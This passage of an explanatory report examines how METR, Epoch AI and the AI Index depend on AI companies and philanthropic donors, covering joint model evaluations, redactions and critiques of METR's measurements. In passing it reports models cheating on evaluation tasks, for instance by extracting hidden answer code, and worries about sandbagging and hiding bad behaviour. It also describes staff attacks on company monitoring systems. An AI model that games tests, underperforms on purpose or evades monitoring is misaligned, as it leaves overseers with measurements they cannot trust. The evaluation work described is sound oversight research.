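METR relies almost entirely on donations for its funding. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters. According to its *Updates* page, METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

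METR has tightened its rule on gifts from people who work at AI companies. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it was open to their donations as long as these made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. Under that rule, OpenAI's staff could have supplied 45% of the budget. Employees often own shares in their company, and a group of large donors could stop giving after a harsh report even if the company did nothing.

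METR's *Why donate?* page now rules out donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of leading AI companies. The words "at the direction of" cover donations that an employee asks a charitable fund to make. The page doesn't explain the change.

METR still accepts free use of models. In the earlier appeal, it said that several companies let it use their models for research even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. This free access therefore supports METR's everyday work as well as the joint tests, but METR's funding statement does not give a monetary value for it.

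METR could probably afford to pay, judging by a rough upper limit for one test. In November 2025 it allowed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task, and its set had 170 tasks. Using the full allowance once on every task would take 5.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $272,000 at $50 per million, Anthropic's list price for the output of Claude Fable 5.1. The real bill would be much lower, because many tasks are short and most providers charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes. Even the upper limit is less than half a percent of $71 million. Paying would make METR's independence easier to defend, but METR would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which it can't simply buy.

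### How a joint assessment works

METR ran its first tests of this kind in early 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. It tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. OpenAI did not supply the final version of GPT-4 or let the testers train the model further. METR later said nobody should regard this work as an audit.

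Joint assessments still begin with a non-disclosure agreement, but METR now gets more access and publishes a report. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also supplied the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding software for tests, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Within METR, only the researchers on an evaluation may see an unreleased model's output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even among themselves.

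METR then runs its own tasks and asks the company about matters the tasks can't settle. If a model deliberately did badly, for example, METR's estimate would be too low. OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results. METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true. In one entry of its published table of assurances, METR says only that OpenAI shared confidential information about METR's assumptions, so readers can't judge that entry.

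Reading the model's reasoning provides a partial check. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. But METR depends on the company to provide the real reasoning and to describe the training honestly. In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR said it had assumed good faith on many points and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

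The company sees a draft before the public does. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before publishing its evaluation. In a note on independence at the top of its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information.

The GPT-5 report also has a note on independence. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted: details and exact wording of the "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. Sato said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report METR did not intend as formal oversight.

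For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence to approve for publication.

METR also reviews risk reports companies write about themselves. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied additional confidential material, and METR also used some it had kept from a previous review. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, the second of which anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, with an appendix on the differences.

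### What a company can keep out

METR describes these restrictions most fully in a footnote to its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR and OpenAI had an "informal understanding" that OpenAI's review was a check for confidential material and gave the company no say over conclusions about safety. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of the review, and that it may freely publish anything based only on information that is now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

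Epoch AI had similarly relied on a verbal promise from OpenAI not to train on FrontierMath. Nothing suggests that OpenAI broke its understanding with METR. But an informal understanding protects a tracker least when a finding is damaging enough that the company wants its lawyers involved.

A fully independent METR could choose what to measure, how to measure it and what to publish without the company's consent. In joint work, METR controls its conclusions but needs permission to show much of the evidence. For its November 2026 report on Anthropic, for example, the company provided internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview its researchers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development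 Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give in its estimates.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" but also that "we redacted a lot", because the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

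Those are good reasons for some redactions, but an outsider can't tell whether a particular one protects a trade secret or saves the company from embarrassment. METR has helped by saying which way the hidden evidence points. It reported that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In October, it said that examples missing from the public version of its review had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

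By its own account, METR went further in accommodating the companies in its Frontier Risk Report. It let them leave the exercise silently, omitted some unflattering claims, and avoided comparing them with one another. The right to leave silently creates the same problem as private testing on Arena. All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers would not necessarily know if a fifth had joined, seen its private report and withdrawn. Avoiding comparisons also removes much of the commercial harm of a bad result, because a customer or regulator who learns that four companies share a weakness has no reason to prefer one over another.

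Confidentiality also restricts what METR's staff can say outside official reports. METR tells them not to comment on AI companies based on private information. They may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at certain tasks, but outside official communication they should avoid blanket statements, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability. METR also warns them that even confirming a lack of access can reveal something. These rules are sensible for people who handle trade secrets, but they limit what some of the best-informed outsiders can say about the companies.

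### Which work needs an invitation

METR can evaluate some models without their developers' involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023 and labels 12 of them partnerships, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three, marked "No company involvement", cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families. METR has also measured some models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, without writing a separate report on each (METR, 2025).

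| METR's work | What the company must supply | What METR can do without its goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| Task-length estimates for released models | Nothing if anyone can download the model; otherwise an ordinary customer account | Nearly all of it |
| Evaluations before release | The unreleased model, its raw reasoning and answers to questions | Test the model after release, with less insight into how it reached its answers |
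| Reviews of companies' risk reports | Internal evidence behind the public text | Criticise the public text |
| Attacks on a company's internal monitoring, to find weaknesses | Access to its systems for weeks | Very little |
| Estimates of how far AI speeds up a company's research | Scores of unreleased models, other internal data and interviews | A rough estimate from public models |

METR therefore needs little goodwill from AI companies to chart the length of tasks their models can complete, at least for models already on sale. A company could close METR's account, but people would notice. METR also didn't need an AI company's invitation to run its trial of how AI affects programmers' productivity.

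A company's goodwill affects whether it gets detailed scrutiny. METR's list of model reports includes no evaluations of models from Google, Meta or xAI, although Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report and xAI has given METR access and tokens. METR can test their public models, but a company can avoid a critical pre-release report by not inviting METR to test its models before release.

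### Does access buy restraint?

The argument that METR depends on AI companies starts with how much it needs from them, and the table largely supports this. Its newest plans increase that need. METR raised its $71 million partly to evaluate monitoring systems, assess risks and investigate incidents, and it would struggle to do much of that from outside the companies. If it lost access, it could therefore lose some donors too, even though no AI company pays it.

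The argument also depends on companies being free to refuse access, and they mostly are. METR said years ago that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements with commitments on access, but that it had none yet. Its current plan for assessing the risk of losing control of AI is still a proposal for how companies "could work with METR". When it defended the terms of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, it supported trying out such tests "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". The lack of a formal relationship makes it easier for companies to agree to evaluations and to stop taking part in them.

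It is much less clear that companies punish criticism. In its May 2026 review, METR said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR access to its internal data starting in August, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as a suitable evaluator to work inside AI companies. A company may want a critic, because approval from a tracker that never objects is worth little. But Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful about safety and has that reputation to protect, so its tolerance of criticism is weak evidence of how Meta or xAI would react.

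The last step in the argument is that METR softens what it publishes to protect its access. The omissions from the Frontier Risk Report are the best evidence for this, but they don't prove that METR was thinking of future invitations. It may have accepted the terms only to get four competitors to take part. Either way, readers did not see some of the unflattering claims.

METR's October 2026 review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting suggests the opposite. METR called the company's August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. A tracker mainly concerned with pleasing its host would have used milder words. METR did agree that the risk was low, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* notes, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards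 and alignment training, and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

METR was also blunt in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected cheating, such as extracting hidden code that described the expected answer, more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The cheating made METR's usual measurement unreliable. If cheating counted as failure, the model could handle tasks of about 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust, rather than choosing one that suited OpenAI.

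It isn't obvious which number OpenAI would have preferred, because an AI company wants a high score for ability and a low estimate of danger, and on METR's tests these can conflict. Any pressure is likely to be more consistent when METR judges risk rather than measuring ability. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. Since its own measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended on the company's information when METR's own tests were least informative.

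METR published its November report on Anthropic while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the report contradicted Anthropic's own risk report. But the same ambiguity makes this weaker evidence of METR's independence, because a finding that a company's AI is making its research much faster alarms people worried about losing control of AI and also attracts some investors.

METR responds that evidence from inside the companies is worth the restrictions. It argues that as models improve, they may learn to hide bad behaviour, and an outsider who tests only the finished model can't tell whether a clean result means that the model is safe or that it has learned to avoid detection. Telling the difference requires access to the company's internal systems. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. Later that year, a METR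 employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which an outsider could not have found from a public account.

The November report is a stronger example because access seems to have changed METR's own view. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. He argues that someone looking only at public models could still have said that the underlying rate of progress had barely changed, but the scores of unreleased models ruled that out. If METR had refused Anthropic's terms, the public would have had only the company's own estimate, which METR found too low.

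This is a good case for accepting access under restrictions. It does not justify letting a company withdraw without saying so publicly, or leaving out a claim because it is unflattering, since neither protects a trade secret. METR could bargain for better terms on both points without giving up the evidence, particularly now that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have publicly endorsed giving outside evaluators access like an employee's.

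Until it gets them, readers have reason to trust criticism in joint assessments more than reassurance. METR's criticism of a company is probably sincere when the company had a chance to object and could withhold further access. A reassuring report is harder to interpret, because METR may have found nothing worse, or may have found something worse that it wasn't free to publish.

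## Philanthropic funding and ties to the AI safety community

METR takes no money from AI companies and Epoch AI takes some, but both get most of their money from philanthropy. Much of it comes from the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, donors and writers who want to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Most of these donors don't sell AI models, so they gain little from a higher score for one company. But they may care a great deal about how fast AI seems to be advancing and how dangerous it looks, and critics say the trackers' work reflects these concerns.

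### Epoch's reliance on one donor

Epoch AI lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving, totaling about $47.8 million. Nearly half of that came in a single grant in October 2026.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
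| March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath improvements |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data centre tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The other donations with published amounts total about $2.2 million, including $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Coefficient Giving therefore accounts for about 96% of the listed sums. Its share of Epoch's total income is lower, because the list omits small donations, client payments and the amount of a gift from Schmidt Sciences. Around 2025, Epoch estimated that share at "roughly 75%". Meeri, who quoted the estimate in a comment on the fundraising site Manifund, doubted it because Epoch did not mention money from industry when describing the rest of its income.

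At either percentage, Epoch would have to shrink drastically if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes how abruptly income can fall in this field. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests AI safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, drawing on its reserves. A single year's revenue can mislead, since a nonprofit may book a grant in one year and spend it over several. Still, few organisations could ignore the views of a donor they depend on this heavily.

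METR's donors are more varied. Its published list includes pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants on AI risk, and gifts that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. The list does not include Coefficient Giving.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about their models. The companies had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources paid for the outside work, and the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

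### What the donors believe and what they own

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been open about why it supports Epoch. Its *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists the first grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". A spokesperson said in 2025 that AI could accelerate science and economic growth but "also poses some unprecedented risks", as Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). Tallinn has funded work for years on the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Both donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Some of its members prioritise preventing disasters that could end civilisation.

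Several donors have also invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, invested too, and so did Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive behind Schmidt Sciences.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to Forbes reports summarised in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated that it was at most 0.8% of the company, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient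 Giving.

Giving the shares away removes the personal gain, but the foundation still has more to spend if Anthropic does well. This gives its grantees hardly any reason to adjust a benchmark score, since no single score is likely to change Anthropic's value much, though a finding that Anthropic's models were unsafe might. METR makes judgements of that kind, and the blogger Kevin Bass has claimed that METR ultimately depends on Moskovitz's money. Protos did not check the claim, and METR's donor list doesn't settle it because the list ends with thanks to unnamed "many others".

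The same problem may grow as Anthropic's staff become rich. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and that grantmakers like Coefficient Giving are well placed to distribute this money. It raises the concern that an AI company's employees could become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. METR refuses gifts from employees of leading AI companies, but this rule may be hard to apply when an employee gives to a pooled fund without specifying where the money should go.

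Holden Karnofsky, a former unpaid adviser to METR, co-founded Open Philanthropy and directed its AI strategy. According to METR's *Holden Karnofsky* page, he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Ajeya Cotra moved from funding AI measurements to making them. Cotra ran a $25 million programme at Open Philanthropy to fund benchmarks for AI agents, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Ajeya Cotra*. Cotra also led the grantmaker's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and now works at METR, assessing the risk of losing control of AI, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra* page.

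Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of the funder's staff have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. Anyone who investigates a grant must keep a list of relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, from telling the other approvers about the conflict to full recusal. These rules should stop a grantmaker from quietly funding a friend, but they don't cover shared views about AI, which may lead a grantmaker to prefer a tracker even without friends there.

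### The charge of bias

The critics' argument has four steps:

1. The main donors believe that AI could soon become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. They choose which trackers to fund.
3. The trackers they fund are therefore full of people who share this belief and study the questions it suggests.
4. As a result, the published picture makes AI look faster or more dangerous than it is.

The best-known criticism of this funding from politics and venture capital comes from David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. He drew on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. As evidence of the campaign's effect, Sacks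 cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the poll is weak evidence of the donors' influence. Roytburg quotes the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what these donors talk about.

Sacks accused AI-risk groups in general, but Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) names METR. The foundation, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US government. Neither objection is relevant to whether METR measures AI correctly.

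Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that wants AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman found that the same people recurred on the members' boards and that, with a few exceptions, the members' money came from the same effective altruist sources. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman also has a view on AI risk, and dismisses the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims".

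### Who gets hired and what gets measured

AI safety donors are mostly open about their beliefs, and they put a lot of money into measurement. Longterm Wiki repeats a forum writer's count that 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical AI safety grants for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. But people who fear a catastrophe don't necessarily want inflated measures of AI progress, because they need to know when the danger is close, and a false alarm would make the next warning easier to ignore.

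In a June 2025 essay, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, described the staff as split on whether advancing AI will benefit society. One co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their users. Another, Tamay Besiroglu, had just left with three colleagues to found Mechanize, which aims to automate work. Sevilla has also written that he became more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch a further $26 million since the essay, so the funder evidently does not require grantees to share its views.

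METR says on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and that it exists to help the world "avoid catastrophic mistakes". It has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) compares this with the rules for accountants, who would usually have to refuse to audit someone they had lived with or dated. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic by that standard.

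A METR researcher who shares the donors' fears may overstate the danger of a new Anthropic model, while one with close friends at the company may understate it. Outsiders can't tell which influence is stronger, or whether either affects the work.

Donors' beliefs have a clearer effect on which questions trackers study. METR tests whether AI models can complete long tasks unaided because a model that can carry out a large project alone could do more damage if it went wrong. The 2023 grant for "worldview investigations" paid Epoch to study a subject that Open Philanthropy had chosen or at least approved. Cotra's programme put $25 million into benchmarks for agents, money that could have gone to tests of whether AI treats job applicants fairly. Although all the resulting figures may be correct, a reader who sees only these figures could conclude that speed and catastrophe are the main things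 worth knowing about AI. Bak-Coleman and colleagues described companies influencing research in much the same way.

### Do the answers lean too?

METR's chart of task lengths is the obvious place to check for distorted results. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart exaggerates what AI can do and lends "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative". He mainly objects to the human times on which METR bases its estimates. METR recruited the people it timed mostly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. It used 286 successful attempts at 97 of its tasks, or about three per task. Many participants lacked experience with the particular problem. On a few tasks taken from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained that software finished 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired.

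If the human times are too long, the models look too capable, but this need not change how fast they seem to improve. If every human time were five times too long, METR's curve would have the same slope but would show models reaching each task length about 16 months too early, because a fivefold increase takes 2.3 doublings at seven months each.

Witkin replies that the error probably isn't uniform, since specialists may save more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose the chart shows models progressing from one-hour to eight-hour tasks in 21 months, which is three doublings, or one every seven months. If specialists really need an hour for the short tasks but only four hours for the long ones, the models' limit has doubled only twice, and the doubling time, one of the most widely quoted figures in AI, rises to ten and a half months.

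None of this shows that anyone at METR wanted longer times. Hiring through friends and colleagues is cheap, and talented acquaintances might well finish sooner than average programmers, which would make the models look less capable. Witkin has found a real weakness in the measurement, but the funding is not needed to explain it.

METR (2026) accepts that its choice of tasks could be another source of bias. Like most benchmark designers, METR mainly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, and tasks chosen this way will tend to show rapid progress. *How to game the METR plot* puts more of the blame on readers. It argues that "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025", and that the AI safety community in particular revised its forecasts and research priorities far too much because of one chart.

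Epoch's biggest known error, the faulty answers in FrontierMath, made AI models look worse at mathematics than they were. An organisation determined to show rapid progress would presumably have looked harder for such faults.

### METR's trial with programmers

In 2025 METR also published one of the most widely discussed pieces of evidence that AI was less useful than people thought. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long they would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned generative AI for each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool, and they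 usually used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers measured the effect as:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means AI saves time. The programmers predicted an S of −24%, economists −39% and machine learning experts −38%. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval of +2% to +39%, so a job that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

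METR could have withheld this result but instead uses it to appeal for donations. A tracker that set out to make AI look powerful would not have published it so prominently. The trial was small, though, and its participants knew their code extremely well, which left less for an AI tool to add. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not mean AI was useless in other settings or that later models wouldn't help.

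METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by 4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR nevertheless believed that the true benefit was probably larger. It had good reasons, although a sceptic might suspect the influence of its donors' outlook, since METR was explaining away a weak result in the expected direction. Some programmers had refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise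 take 20. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

METR was less careful when it summarised the trial. In the full account, it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement since early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration". The report also mentions the missing tasks, but anyone who read only this summary would think the evidence was stronger than it is.

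### What open data can catch

METR published the data from both trials, so outsiders can check its interpretation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. This supports METR's explanation, because the missing tasks were mostly of that kind, but it does not show how much time AI would have saved on them.

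Witkin also relied on METR's openness for his critique. He used its public code repository to identify 35 of the 46 task families in one of its main sets, and found that 21 contained tasks or solutions that were already public, so models might have seen them in training. Likewise, Auspurg and Brüderl could correct the study of researchers' views on immigration only because they had its data.

Open data can expose calculation errors and overconfident summaries, but not a benchmark that nobody funded or a task that a programmer withheld. Finding a shared blind spot would require a rival study by people with different beliefs and funding. They could build their own tasks, time specialists on familiar work and publish their predictions beforehand. A reader of Witkin's essay similarly suggested that critics write down what they expect a better sample to show and ask METR or another group to test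 it. If the rival study found a similar doubling time, the donors' beliefs would matter far less.

Such a study need not be expensive. The programmers in METR's first trial worked about 490 hours at $150 an hour, for a total of roughly $74,000. Staff time would add a good deal to that, but a venture capitalist who thinks METR exaggerates could easily afford to repeat the experiment.

### The opposite charge

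Some people who fear advanced AI make nearly the opposite complaint. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 LessWrong essay by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks, argues that METR's chart probably increases the risk of catastrophe by encouraging investment in AI. It quotes two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who cited METR's figures in January 2026 and wrote that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. It also compares the chart to Moore's law, the prediction of steady progress in computer chips that manufacturers came to treat as a target. The essay makes the same complaint about Epoch's measurements of general abilities.

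A commenter replied that METR released the chart in March 2025, too late to have influenced models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that progress depends on the scale of training, not on what anyone believes. The first point is correct but applies only to older models. The second overlooks that investors pay for the computers, so their beliefs can affect the scale of training. But they had many other reasons to invest in AI by 2026, and nobody has measured how much money the chart attracted.

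Both charges could be true, because an exaggerated chart could frighten voters and excite investors at the same time, but they call for different remedies. METR should correct its numbers if they are wrong. If they are right but help the wrong people, the essay recommends less general measurement and more work that is "opinionated on how AI development should continue", such as testing whether people can monitor a model's behaviour.

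Epoch rejects that approach. It calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, does not lobby and makes no policy recommendations. It will explain what a policy would do, though. For example, it might estimate how many developers a law would cover if it applied above a given computing-power threshold, and point out that the threshold must rise if the law is to stay narrow. That comes close to advice, but people on either side of the debate could use it. Neutrality on policy also removes the temptation to skew figures to help a favored bill pass. It doesn't make Epoch's choice of subjects neutral, and Epoch says it has "an opinionated view on what questions are most important".

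Epoch's largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds advocacy. It gave $423,500 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety". It can therefore fund both the people who measure AI and the people who use such measurements to argue for new rules.

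## Shares, company posts and spin-off firms

Trackers and the people who run them can also gain from AI through what they own and where else they work. A tracker can buy shares in AI companies, and members of its board or committees can hold posts at those companies or run AI firms of their own. An AI company can buy part of an organisation that tests its models.

### Epoch's shares

Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within what it calls a diversified portfolio. It says any gains would give it more to spend "in scenarios when our work matters most". The investment is a hedge, because if AI advances quickly, the shares will probably have risen when people need good data about AI more urgently. The shares may do badly if progress stalls, but Epoch's work will also matter less in that case.

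Shares meet all three of Bero and Grundy's tests for a conflict of interest, and these shares give Epoch a reason to welcome good news about AI. Its estimates of data centre construction, chip supply and electricity demand are more exposed to this conflict than its benchmark scores, because investors trade on such figures. Epoch also advises investors, including Sequoia Capital Global Equities, which commissioned research on AI training trends in 2025, and a unit of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates.

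But the shares gain value when AI companies do well, whatever Epoch predicts, so an exaggerated report would help Epoch only if it moved the market. Suppose Epoch held $5 million of these stocks and one misleading chart raised their price by 0.1%, a remarkable effect for a nonprofit. Epoch would gain $5,000 and risk the reputation that brought it a $22.7 million grant in October 2026.

A large holding in one small company would be more worrying, since a single report could move the company's share price. Epoch's funders page doesn't give the portfolio's size or list the companies in it, and its statement covers the organisation's money but not its employees' savings.

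Owning shares might also have a slower effect. People who expect fast progress buy AI stocks, and then have one more reason not to reconsider that expectation. Nobody appears to have shown that this has affected an Epoch figure, and some of Epoch's work is evidence against such a bias. It has studied bottlenecks that could slow AI down, such as a shortage of training data, and it published the trade data on chip smuggling, which chipmakers probably did not welcome.

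### Company posts at the AI Index

Employees of AI companies help direct Stanford's AI Index. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the 18 members of its steering committee, five of whom have a company among their affiliations. It also credits contributors to each chapter for data, analysis, advice and commentary.

| Committee member | Company | Chapters that credit them |
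|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | Anthropic | None |
| James Manyika | Google | Economy; Science |
| Juan Carlos Niebles | Salesforce | Technical Performance |
| Yoav Shoham | AI21 Labs | Research and Development; Technical Performance |
| Terah Lyons | JPMorgan Chase | None |

Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* also lists Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce Research, as chair-elect.

Stanford HAI (2026) says the committee "leads" the annual report, and all the committee's members are among the report's 23 named authors. Stanford HAI doesn't explain who makes the final choice of benchmarks, or whether Clark steps aside when a chapter discusses Anthropic.

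Some AI companies are also supporting partners of the Index. The report shows the partners only as logos, but a separate set of notes on it, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), lists them as Google, OpenAI, Coefficient Giving, the US National Science Foundation, the data firm Quid and the IT company Infosys. Google therefore has a committee member and is also a partner.

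The Index mostly compiles data from others, including Epoch, LinkedIn and McKinsey, so a committee member could not easily raise a model's score. The committee could more easily influence which findings the report includes and which become the 15 "top takeaways" that journalists are most likely to read. A committee that wanted to please these companies would feature their successes and leave out their failings.

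The 2026 edition doesn't look like the work of such a committee. One of the research chapter's main findings is that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Stanford HAI names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of their training data. Each of the three has a member on the committee, its logo among the partners' logos, or both. The economic findings include an estimate that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to US consumers, which Google would presumably welcome, but they also show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024.

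This evidence is limited because the companies' secrecy was already common knowledge in the field, and only the drafts would show whether the committee left out any findings. The report's introduction argues that neutral measurement is in demand because much of the data comes from organisations "with a stake in the technology's success", a description that also fits Anthropic and Google.

ARC Prize offers some of its donors a comparable role. According to its donor page, a select few may join advisory groups "contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria", and significant contributors may be invited to join the board. The largest gift with a published amount is $100,000 from Google, whose models the foundation tests. ARC Prize doesn't say whether Google has taken up either offer.

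### Ndea and Mechanize

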